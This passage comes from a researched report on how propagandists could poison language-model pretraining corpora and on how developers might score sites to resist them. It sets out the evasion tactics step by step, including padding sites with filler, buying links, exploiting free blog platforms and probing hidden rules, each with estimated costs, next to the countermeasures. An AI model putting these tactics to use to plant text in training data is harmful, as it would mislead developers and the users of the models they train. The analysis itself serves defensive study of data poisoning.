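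Thrush and colleagues did train models, using a different kind of site score. They measured how well each of 90 public language models predicted the text of each domain. A domain scored highly if the models that predicted its text best also did best on benchmarks. They then selected the highest-scoring domains until they had enough text. As an optional last step, they trained a classifier to tell the selected domains from the rest and used it to choose individual pages, which improved the results slightly. In later experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method beat the DataComp-LM classifier on raw web text, but gave no benefit on text that other filters had already cleaned.

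Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, applied the same idea to single documents, using six models instead of 90. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on their selection scored 5.3 points higher on average than one trained on randomly selected data. Selecting whole domains by the method of Thrush and colleagues scored 4.8 points lower than their method, barely above random selection. Shum and colleagues explain that pages within a domain vary in quality, so selecting by domain admits some weak pages and excludes some good ones, and that it also reduces diversity. Some of the difference may instead come from the choice of models, because a page classifier trained on the domain scores still scored 4.1 points lower than their method.

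### Filling a site with harmless text

If weak pages benefit from good pages on the same site, a seeder can add good pages to the site. Suppose a seeder has 100 planted pages of 500 tokens each, which score 0.1 because they consist of slogans. Harmless filler pages of the same length score 0.8. The developer keeps every site that scores at least 0.6, or on which at least 60% of pages score above 0.5.

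| Site score | Filler needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 250 pages |
| Median | 101 pages |
| Share above 0.5 | 150 pages |
| Mean weighted by tokens | 125,000 tokens, on any number of pages |

At one cent per page, the filler costs between $1.01 and $2.50. For the weighted mean, a single novel-length document would be enough, and copying a novel costs nothing. The developer should calculate site scores after deduplication, which would remove a copied novel.

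Filler also uses up crawl budget. When the site score is the mean of its page scores, only 29% of the site's pages carry the seeder's message. If the crawler takes 200 pages from an unknown domain, about 57 of them carry the message, so the seeder needs 3.5 times as many domains as it would without filler. The extra domains probably cost more than the filler.

Stronger shrinkage does little to prevent this. With a k of 1,000, the seeder needs 1,750 filler pages instead of 250, which raises the total cost to $17.50. An honest site whose pages average 0.8 would need 1,500 pages to pass the same cutoff, and most honest sites will never have that many.

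Nobody seems to have documented a seeder padding a site with filler in this way, perhaps because few would need to. A false article in good prose already gets a high page score without filler around it. Filler matters more if the site score measures whether the site's claims are true.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) scored websites by the accuracy of the claims on their pages. They extracted 2.8 billion simple claims, such as a person's nationality, from more than 2 billion pages. Their program estimated which claims were true from how many sources made them and how accurate those sources were. It then scored each site by the average probability that its claims were true, and repeated both steps until the results settled.

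The score had little connection with popularity. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The team also checked 100 sites that had scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 had too few non-trivial facts. The team gives the example of a site about Hindi films, where most of the extracted facts state that a film is in Hindi. Trivial facts can earn a high score, so a site with 9,900 obvious truths and 100 lies would be 99% accurate.

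Manufactured sites could also outvote honest ones. In an example from the paper, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If every source is equally accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, the formula makes the American answer 99.5% likely. If three more pages said Kenyan, the Kenyan answer would be about 94% likely. Starting from a database of known facts, as the team did in some experiments, protects well-established facts like this one, but not facts about an event that happened last week. The program also needs to recognise when one site has copied another, which the team considered an unsolved problem at web scale.

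### Remedies for filler

A developer can give each page the lower of its own score and its site's score. Filler then can't raise a bad page, because the site score can only lower a page's weight. The table compares this rule with averaging the two scores:

| Page | Page score | Site score | Average | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans on a padded site | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Well-written false article on the same site | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
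| Good essay on a mediocre site | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, both rules reject the slogans and accept the false article, but only the average keeps the essay, so averaging does better on these three pages. However, a seeder could get the slogans past the averaging rule by adding enough filler to push the site score above 0.9. Filler would not get them past the stricter rule. Nobody seems to have trained a model on text selected with either rule, so it is unknown how much it harms a model to lose good pages from mediocre sites.

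Another option is to look for sites whose page scores vary unusually widely. In the example with 250 filler pages, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.32. Ostendorff's figures for the DataComp-LM classifier imply a typical standard deviation of about 0.21 within a host. To match that, the seeder would need about 850 filler pages, which would cost another $6. The planted pages would then be only about a tenth of the site, making the crawl budget a more serious obstacle.

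This test would also flag honest sites with mixed content, such as a newspaper with long investigations and pages of share prices. So a flag is a better reason to score a site's pages individually than to block the site. The test misses seeders whose planted pages score as well as their filler.

### Predicting credibility from links and text

A score based on both text and links should be harder to fake than one based on text alone. CrediBench, the collection of web graphs and labels from Kondrup and colleagues, lets researchers train models that use both. In their main test, the team trained models to predict the Domain Quality Ratings, the combined expert scores from 0 to 1 for news sites. They used 60% of the domains for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

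For text, a language model converted each domain's pages into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learned to predict the rating from those numbers. For links, a graph neural network combined information from sites up to three links away. Each site started with random numbers, so the links were the network's only information about the sites.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
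| None: the same guess for every site | 0.167 |
| Domain name only, rated by GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text, one month | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

Compared with guessing the same score for every site, text alone reduces the error by 29% and the full model reduces it by 36%. Adding one month of link data to the text helps only slightly, which suggests that the two overlap. An average error of 0.107 is large for a filter, given that the expert ratings of Fox News and MSNBC differ by only 0.06. The full model's worst error was 0.515. The full model could help a developer pick sites for human review, but it would make many mistakes near any cutoff.

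The usefulness of links also varied from month to month. In a related task of labeling sites simply as credible or not, a model that used only links was right 74.3% of the time on the November 2024 graph and 54.0% on the December graph. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three months the team studied. Models that also used text kept most of their accuracy.

In the credible-or-not task, about 98% of the labelled domains appear in the phishing datasets and less than 1% in the misinformation datasets. Most of the sites labelled "reliable" also come from the phishing datasets, where the label means only that a site isn't a phishing site. The best model's accuracy of 85% therefore mostly measures how well it separates phishing sites from ordinary websites, and a propaganda site that does no phishing could easily count as ordinary.

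Kondrup and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of label and tested it on the full mixture to see how well one kind transfers to the others. Training on phishing labels alone gave 76.4%, close to the 77.4% from all the labels, as expected when most of the test data is phishing data. Training on misinformation labels alone gave 47.1%, worse than always choosing the more common answer.

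The low accuracy probably means that the classifier gave almost every site the same label. The team also reports a macro F1 score of 32.0, which averages performance on credible and non-credible sites. A classifier that put every site in one class and was right 47.1% of the time would get exactly that score. The classifier in the paper had learned to tell good news sites from bad ones, which is little help in spotting a fake bank. So the result doesn't show that misinformation sites are impossible to detect. For a developer worried about seeders, it would be more informative to train on phishing and test only on misinformation, but the paper doesn't report that test.

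The error of 0.107 is more relevant to planted text because it comes from ratings of news sites. But experts had already rated all of those sites, and a newly manufactured site may differ from them in its text and links. The team also didn't test the model against anyone trying to fool it.

### One name, millions of authors

All of these scores rely on a site having one publisher, or at least one standard of quality. This is far from true of the largest platforms. Nagel counted 5,176,495 known subdomains of blogspot.com in 2021, most of them presumably separate blogs. A seeder's 1,000 blogs would be about 0.02% of that total. If all the blogs share one score, the seeder can't noticeably lower it, however bad the seeder's blogs are, and so has no reason to protect it.

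Facebook poses a slightly different problem because its authors share a single host. It ranks first in the betweenness scores of Badoni and colleagues, so anyone with a free page there would get the top score. But few of these pages reach a corpus through Common Crawl, which misses much of social media.

A developer can attach reputation at four levels:

| Level | Example | Data needed | Cost of a new identity |
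|---|---|---|---|
| Registered domain | example.com | The page's address and a list of suffixes | About $10 a year |
| Host | anna.example.com | The page's address | Nothing for the domain's owner; often a free account on a platform |
| Path | example.com/anna | The address and a rule for each site | The same as for a host |
| Author | "By Anna Berg" | Bylines or account records | Nothing, if nobody checks names |

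Data for the top two levels is easy to get. According to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, Common Crawl's URL index has separate columns for the host and the registered domain, so a single query can group pages by either one.

Paths are harder because sites organise them differently. The first part of the path might be an author's name on one site, a year on another and a language on a third. A developer could write rules for the few hundred largest platforms and give every other site a single score. Scoring by path would also separate a newspaper's news pages from a section it rents out, provided that section has its own folder.

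Scoring authors would be the fairest system in principle, since good writers could keep their reputations when they moved between sites. But two people can share a name, one person can use several, and anyone can put a respected journalist's name on an article. Platforms can identify accounts much more reliably, but a developer would need their cooperation to use that information.

Finer levels also leave fewer pages for each score. Dong and colleagues had the same problem with facts, so their program started with the smallest possible sources and merged any with fewer than five facts into a larger unit, up to the whole website. Merging reduced the program's average squared error from 0.105 to 0.090 when it started without known facts, but raised the error slightly, from 0.054 to 0.059, when it started with them. Small units seem to work better when a developer has independent evidence about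 them.

A milder form of merging is to shrink each blog's score towards its platform's average instead of the web's. For example, with a k of 8, a blog with three pages averaging 0.9 on a platform that averages 0.2 scores 0.39. It would score 0.46 if the developer used the web average of 0.3. A new blog then starts with the average score of other blogs that were just as easy to create.

A seeder can still abandon any blog whose score falls below 0.2 and open another that starts at 0.2. To remove this advantage, the developer would have to start every new blog at the score of the worst existing one, which would also lower the starting scores of honest new blogs.

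### The Public Suffix List

To find a page's registered domain, a program has to know which endings people can register names under. Keeping the last two parts of the host name works for news.example.com but not for news.example.co.uk, where it gives co.uk and merges a large share of British companies into one site.

The Public Suffix List solves this problem. Volunteers maintain it with support from Mozilla, and browsers use it to stop one site from setting cookies for another. A program finds the longest ending on the list that matches the host name, then keeps that ending and the part just before it. For news.example.co.uk, the longest match is co.uk, so the registered domain is example.co.uk.

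The list has one section for official endings, such as .com and .co.uk, and another for private ones, such as github.io, which companies submit because they let the public create names under them. A program that uses both sections treats anna.github.io and boris.github.io as separate domains, while a program that uses only the official section treats them as parts of github.io. Common Crawl's domain graph takes the second approach at least for Blogspot, which it counts as one domain.

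Using the private section of the Public Suffix List is fairer to bloggers, but it lets someone build a link farm without paying to register domains. If every free blog counted as a domain, only the work of creating accounts and the platform's spam defences would limit link farms. The list is also incomplete because a platform's owner has to request an entry, so two similar blogging services can get opposite treatment for reasons unrelated to their content.

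A developer can use different levels for different purposes. With link scores and crawl budgets, each additional name gives its owner more influence, so these should use the official section, where every name costs money. A new blog's text score depends on its own pages, so the developer could score text by individual blog, while still counting links and limiting total tokens for the platform as a whole. A seeder with 1,000 free blogs would then share the platform's limit with millions of other people, including honest bloggers. If the limit didn't depend on quality, the seeder could crowd some of them out. To prevent this, the developer would have to fill the limit with the best-scoring blogs first, which again favours whoever writes best for the classifier.

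## What happens once seeders know the signals

Anyone who learns how developers score sites can build a site that scores well. Marketers are already trying to raise sites' harmonic centrality, the link score Common Crawl uses to set crawl budgets, but propagandists are not known to be doing so.

### A link score that marketers already pursue

Common Crawl publishes its ranks and encourages site owners to look at them. In January 2026 Burns, its web intelligence lead, told search marketers on the AI SEO & Business Automation Podcast that a site with new links from the web's core would be crawled "a lot more often". In June, *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) offered marketers a free guide with five checks that take about 90 minutes. One of the five is harmonic centrality, according to Youngblood's *How to Run an AI Visibility Audit*. Later that month a marketing agency passed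 on the advice about links from the core in *AI Visibility Starts at Crawl Time* (Libert, 2026).

The guide is also useful to honest sites, because some hosting and security services block AI crawlers by default and the owners never find out.

Seeders can do much of their research with free tools. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) introduced charts of how the rankings of the top 1,000 domains have changed over time. In *Built two free SEO tools on CC Web Graph data* (2026), a hobbyist who posts as "Aussie Picker" offered two programs, one that ranks 120 million domains and one that lists up to 100,000 domains linking to a given site, with a score for each. He processed the data on one home computer. In *The Hidden Authority Signal*, Yesilyurt (2026) reports scanning expired domains and finding a few with good ranks.

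Nobody has shown that a higher rank changes a trained model's output. Burns argues that better-ranked sites get crawled more often, appear in more archives and therefore make up more of the training data. The last step is doubtful because developers who merge archives remove duplicate pages. The top-ranked domains are also among those that chatbots cite most, but even Burns thinks the most likely reason is their genuine authority. He also quotes preliminary figures from a marketing firm, in which chatbots cited the first Google result 46% to 48% of the time and the tenth about 20%. That pattern suggests an effect of live search rather than training. Yesilyurt lists the effect of rank among the things "we don't yet know", but he ends his page by calling rank one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations.

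### Propaganda in archives, corpora and models

Researchers have found the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl, but they haven't shown that a model learned from them.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that he associates with the network. He found nearly 2 million documents from 2024 alone. He also searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company Nvidia, and found 30 such documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. He suggests that the quality filter is poor at recognising subtle propaganda.

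Brandizzi's list may include some ordinary newspapers, because long-established papers in Ukraine and Slovakia use the name "Pravda" ("truth"). Ukrainian and Slovak make up 68% of the documents in his language breakdown, which leaves out English. His count also starts in 2013, before the network existed by ISD's dating. He classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. If that share also held in Nemotron's high-quality part, about 590 of the 21,998 documents there would fall in that class.

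DFRLab tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, could reproduce an article from its first sentence. The model reproduced almost word for word an article about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though the archives held nearly 10,000 of its pages. RT's prominence might explain the difference, or other sites might have copied the RT article. The test can't determine whether models reproduce articles from the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of those articles appeared.

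DFRLab also found that a site's design can matter more than its reputation. Common Crawl had archived many sites from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese operation, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text because the sites load it with scripts, which the crawler doesn't run.

Even if every archived page from the English Pravda site reached a corpus, they would make up only 0.0003% of the Olmo 3 mix (40,000 pages at 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used doses of 0.001% to 0.1% to test whether planted text shifts a model's preference between two rival entities. Pravda's share of the text on a particular subject could be much higher, especially in a small language.

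At least one developer has found source lists insufficient against propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. The developers blocked domains on lists of propaganda sites, such as those banned by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including some honest reporting on the war.

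In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained coders label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites also carried such content. A score that rates whole sites can't solve this problem, even if the score is very hard to fake.

### The dispute over chatbot answers

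In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower rate from a later test. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

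The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording some of them to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test was small, with 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard, asked on one day and only in English.

They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, most of which closely matched stories on Pravda sites. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, the citations should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

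Planted training text should have its greatest effect on subjects with few other sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes that a seeder can look for such subjects on purpose. A data void and a deliberate campaign can therefore both contribute to the same answer, and the security publication Lawfare describes both doing so.

A link in an answer usually means that the chatbot found the page through live search, which it can do even if the page wasn't in its training data. Neither test separated live search from training, so both are better evidence about search results than about pretraining. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same questions with search turned off and, ideally, by comparing a model trained on the network's pages with one trained without them.

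### When a known rule still works

Strategic classification is the study of classifying people who change their features to suit the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with unread books. In the paper's model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes only if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort the change takes.

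For a site, let *x* be the number of good links it has, *t* the number the rule requires, *c* the price of a link and *G* the gain from passing. A seeder buys links if:

*c* × (*t* − *x*) < *G*

A seeder who starts with no links therefore gives up once *t* reaches *G*/*c*. In the earlier example, a high rank saved a seeder up to $1,790 a year. To deter that seeder, the rule would have to require 18 links at $100 each, or 179 if they came from link-farm domains at $10 each.

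Raising the requirement also affects honest sites. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified. To keep out people who can fake a few points, the decision-maker raises the bar to 52, and qualified people with 50 or 51 must now spend effort or money to reach it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average effort or money that qualified people must spend to be accepted.

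In the standard model, qualified people do what it takes to meet a higher threshold, and the decision-maker loses no accuracy. That is unlikely to happen with training data. A mattress company may buy links to get into a corpus, but a village museum has probably never heard of harmonic centrality and won't try to raise its score, so the developer loses the museum's text. The sites that meet the higher threshold will mostly be those with something to sell or promote.

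A rule can also keep working after people learn it if the easiest way to satisfy it is to improve the quality it is meant to measure. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies cases in which the same action raises both a person's score and that quality. A school that admits pupils on a maths test rewards learning maths. Source signals fit this poorly, because a site can earn a high score with one page and plant a claim on another. A seeder's excellent guide to tax forms improves the web and attracts honest links, but those links also raise the weight of a false article about an election on the same site.

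Some features are hard for a seeder to game because changing them defeats the seeder's purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer could look more honest by removing a link to malware, but the message would then be useless to the spammer. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. For planted text, the equivalent would be testing whether its claims agree with independent sources, since a seeder can't pass that test without dropping the false claim. Scoring sites by factual accuracy comes closest to this, but it works badly for recent events.

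### The price of several signals at once

A developer can combine signals so that faking one isn't enough. Suppose it costs a seeder $3 to fill a site with harmless text, $36 a year to fake visits, $100 to plant a Wikipedia citation and $1,000 to buy a strong link. An old domain with a strong link and a citation costs $700. The first two prices roughly follow the earlier estimates, and the citation and link prices are hypothetical. Suppose also each of the four signals covers 30% of good sites, independently of the others.

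| Signals required | Cheapest way to pass | Cost | Good sites kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | Filler | $3 | 76% |
| Any two | Filler and visits | $39 | 35% |
| Any three | Filler, visits and a citation | $139 | 8% |
| All four | Old domain, filler and visits | $739 | 1% |

A seeder pays only for the cheapest signal if any one is enough, but needs all four if the rule requires them all. One purchase can supply more than one signal. The four would cost $1,139 if bought separately, and the old domain saves $400 of that. On real sites the signals overlap, because a well-known site tends to have links, visitors and citations. Requiring all four would keep more good sites than the table shows, and accepting any one would keep fewer.

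When a score is a weighted average of many signals, a seeder can choose which ones to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that if a rule adds up weighted features and the cost of faking each one rises in proportion to the amount, the cheapest way to pass is to fake only one feature. Adding another signal to such a sum can therefore make cheating cheaper but never more expensive, as long as the existing weights and the cutoff stay the same. To prevent this, the developer has to limit how many points any single signal can contribute.

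A seeder may also get some signals without paying for them. ISD found that 34 sites with more than a million visits a month, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, had linked to Pravda articles as reliable sources. NewsGuard linked to one with a warning, but a link score counts that link too. DFRLab found that Wikipedia also links to the network's sites. A seeder whose domain has both kinds of link would need to spend only $39 more to pass all four tests. However, most of the Wikipedia links go to a single domain, so the network's other domains may not have both kinds.

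At these prices, even the strictest rule doesn't deter a seeder who gains $1,790. The developer can reduce the gain by limiting how much text it takes from each site. In the earlier example, the well-ranked site supplied 7.2 million sampled tokens a year and saved the seeder about 25 cents per thousand. A limit of 3 million tokens would cut the saving to about $750, barely more than the $739 it costs to pass. An honest newspaper with the same sampling and survival rates would reach the limit at about 27 articles a day.

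### Benchmark gains and resistance

The best link-based mix in the experiments by Badoni and colleagues took half of its text from the least central hosts. Low centrality is the easiest condition for a seeder to meet, because a new site with hardly any links already has it.

The training set was about 14% of the pool, so random selection would include about 14% of the pages on any kind of host. If the team filled the peripheral half of the mix starting with the lowest-ranked hosts, that half includes every page from the bottom 7% of the pool. A planted page there would be seven times as likely to enter the training set as under random selection. A mix of central hosts alone would exclude it. The team discarded pages from hosts that weren't in the web graph, so the seeder would still need a few links to the site, but they wouldn't have to come from reputable sites.

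A developer who chooses a mix by its benchmark score would see the gain of 1.6 points but not the added exposure, because the benchmark doesn't measure it. The gain could also be due to chance. Leaving out the peripheral half would discard a lot of specialised text from honest sites, so a better compromise might be to fill it only with hosts that have been in the graph for several years under the same owner. Nobody has tested whether the gain would remain under that restriction.

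### Older scores

If a developer uses year-old link scores, a seeder has to pay for links a year before they have any effect. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl began collecting much more of the English Pravda site in November 2024, probably because the site had become more valuable to the crawler. If the crawler had used year-old scores, it might have collected few of the 40,000 pages it had archived by November 2025.

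The English site had been growing since 2023, so a delay may not discourage a patient operation. A delay also fails against someone who buys an old domain, because the previous owner earned last year's score. And it makes legitimate new sites wait a year.

Waiting may help mainly by giving others time to expose the site. If a manufactured site had a 5% chance of exposure each month, the cumulative chance would reach 46% after a year and 60% after 18 months.

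### Random checks

How high the chance of exposure must be depends on what the seeder stands to lose. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, checks deter a cheat who has no honest way to pass if:

chance of detection × (gain + penalty) ≥ gain − cost of faking

Developers can't fine an anonymous seeder, but they can block the seeder's other sites. The table uses the $1,790 gain and gives the chance of detection needed:

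| Cost of faking | Seeder loses one site | Seeder also loses other sites worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | 98% | 15% |
| $739 | 59% | 9% |

If a seeder loses only one site when caught, reviewers would have to check sites very often. A reviewer who looked at 50 sites a day would need more than three years to check 59% of the 100,000 most heavily weighted sites. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. Most of the sites that ISD examined treated a Pravda article as credible, so even people who write about the news often miss the problem or don't mind it.

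Blocking all of a seeder's sites requires far fewer checks, and it suits networks that keep many sites on one domain. But the developer has to know who owns each site. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers lighter penalties and more checks. A model developer resembles the firm, since wrongly blocking twenty small newspapers with a common owner would hardly affect the model.

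### Secret rules

A developer can also keep part of the rule secret. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study people who know only a range of possible rules and act only if they can satisfy all of them. Hiding only the cutoff works like raising the cost of faking. Suppose the real requirement is 20 links, but seeders know only that it lies between 10 and 30. At $100 per link, a cautious seeder pays $3,000 instead of $2,000, while an honest site still needs only 20 links.

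Hiding which signal counts could work even better. If a site must pass a particular one of the four tests above, but only the developer knows which, a cautious seeder pays $739 to pass all four, while an honest site still needs to pass just that one.

Seeders don't have to be cautious, though. One who spends $3 on filler for a one-in-four chance of gaining $1,790 can expect to gain about $450. A seeder with many cheap sites can also try a different signal on each and see which sites get through.

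A hidden rule can produce more errors than a published one, because qualified people misjudge what they need to do and the decision-maker misjudges how they will respond (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, 2021). In the paper's experiments with loan data, secrecy could do the most harm to people with few social connections. The effect is probably smaller for training corpora, because most honest publishers don't adapt to the rule, whether or not it is public. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who see only past rules, much like seeders who study last year's corpus. Hiding the current rule from them can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes in the worst case.

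Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. When developers release their corpora, anyone can easily estimate the cutoff by comparing the public ranks of the sites that got in with those of the sites that didn't.
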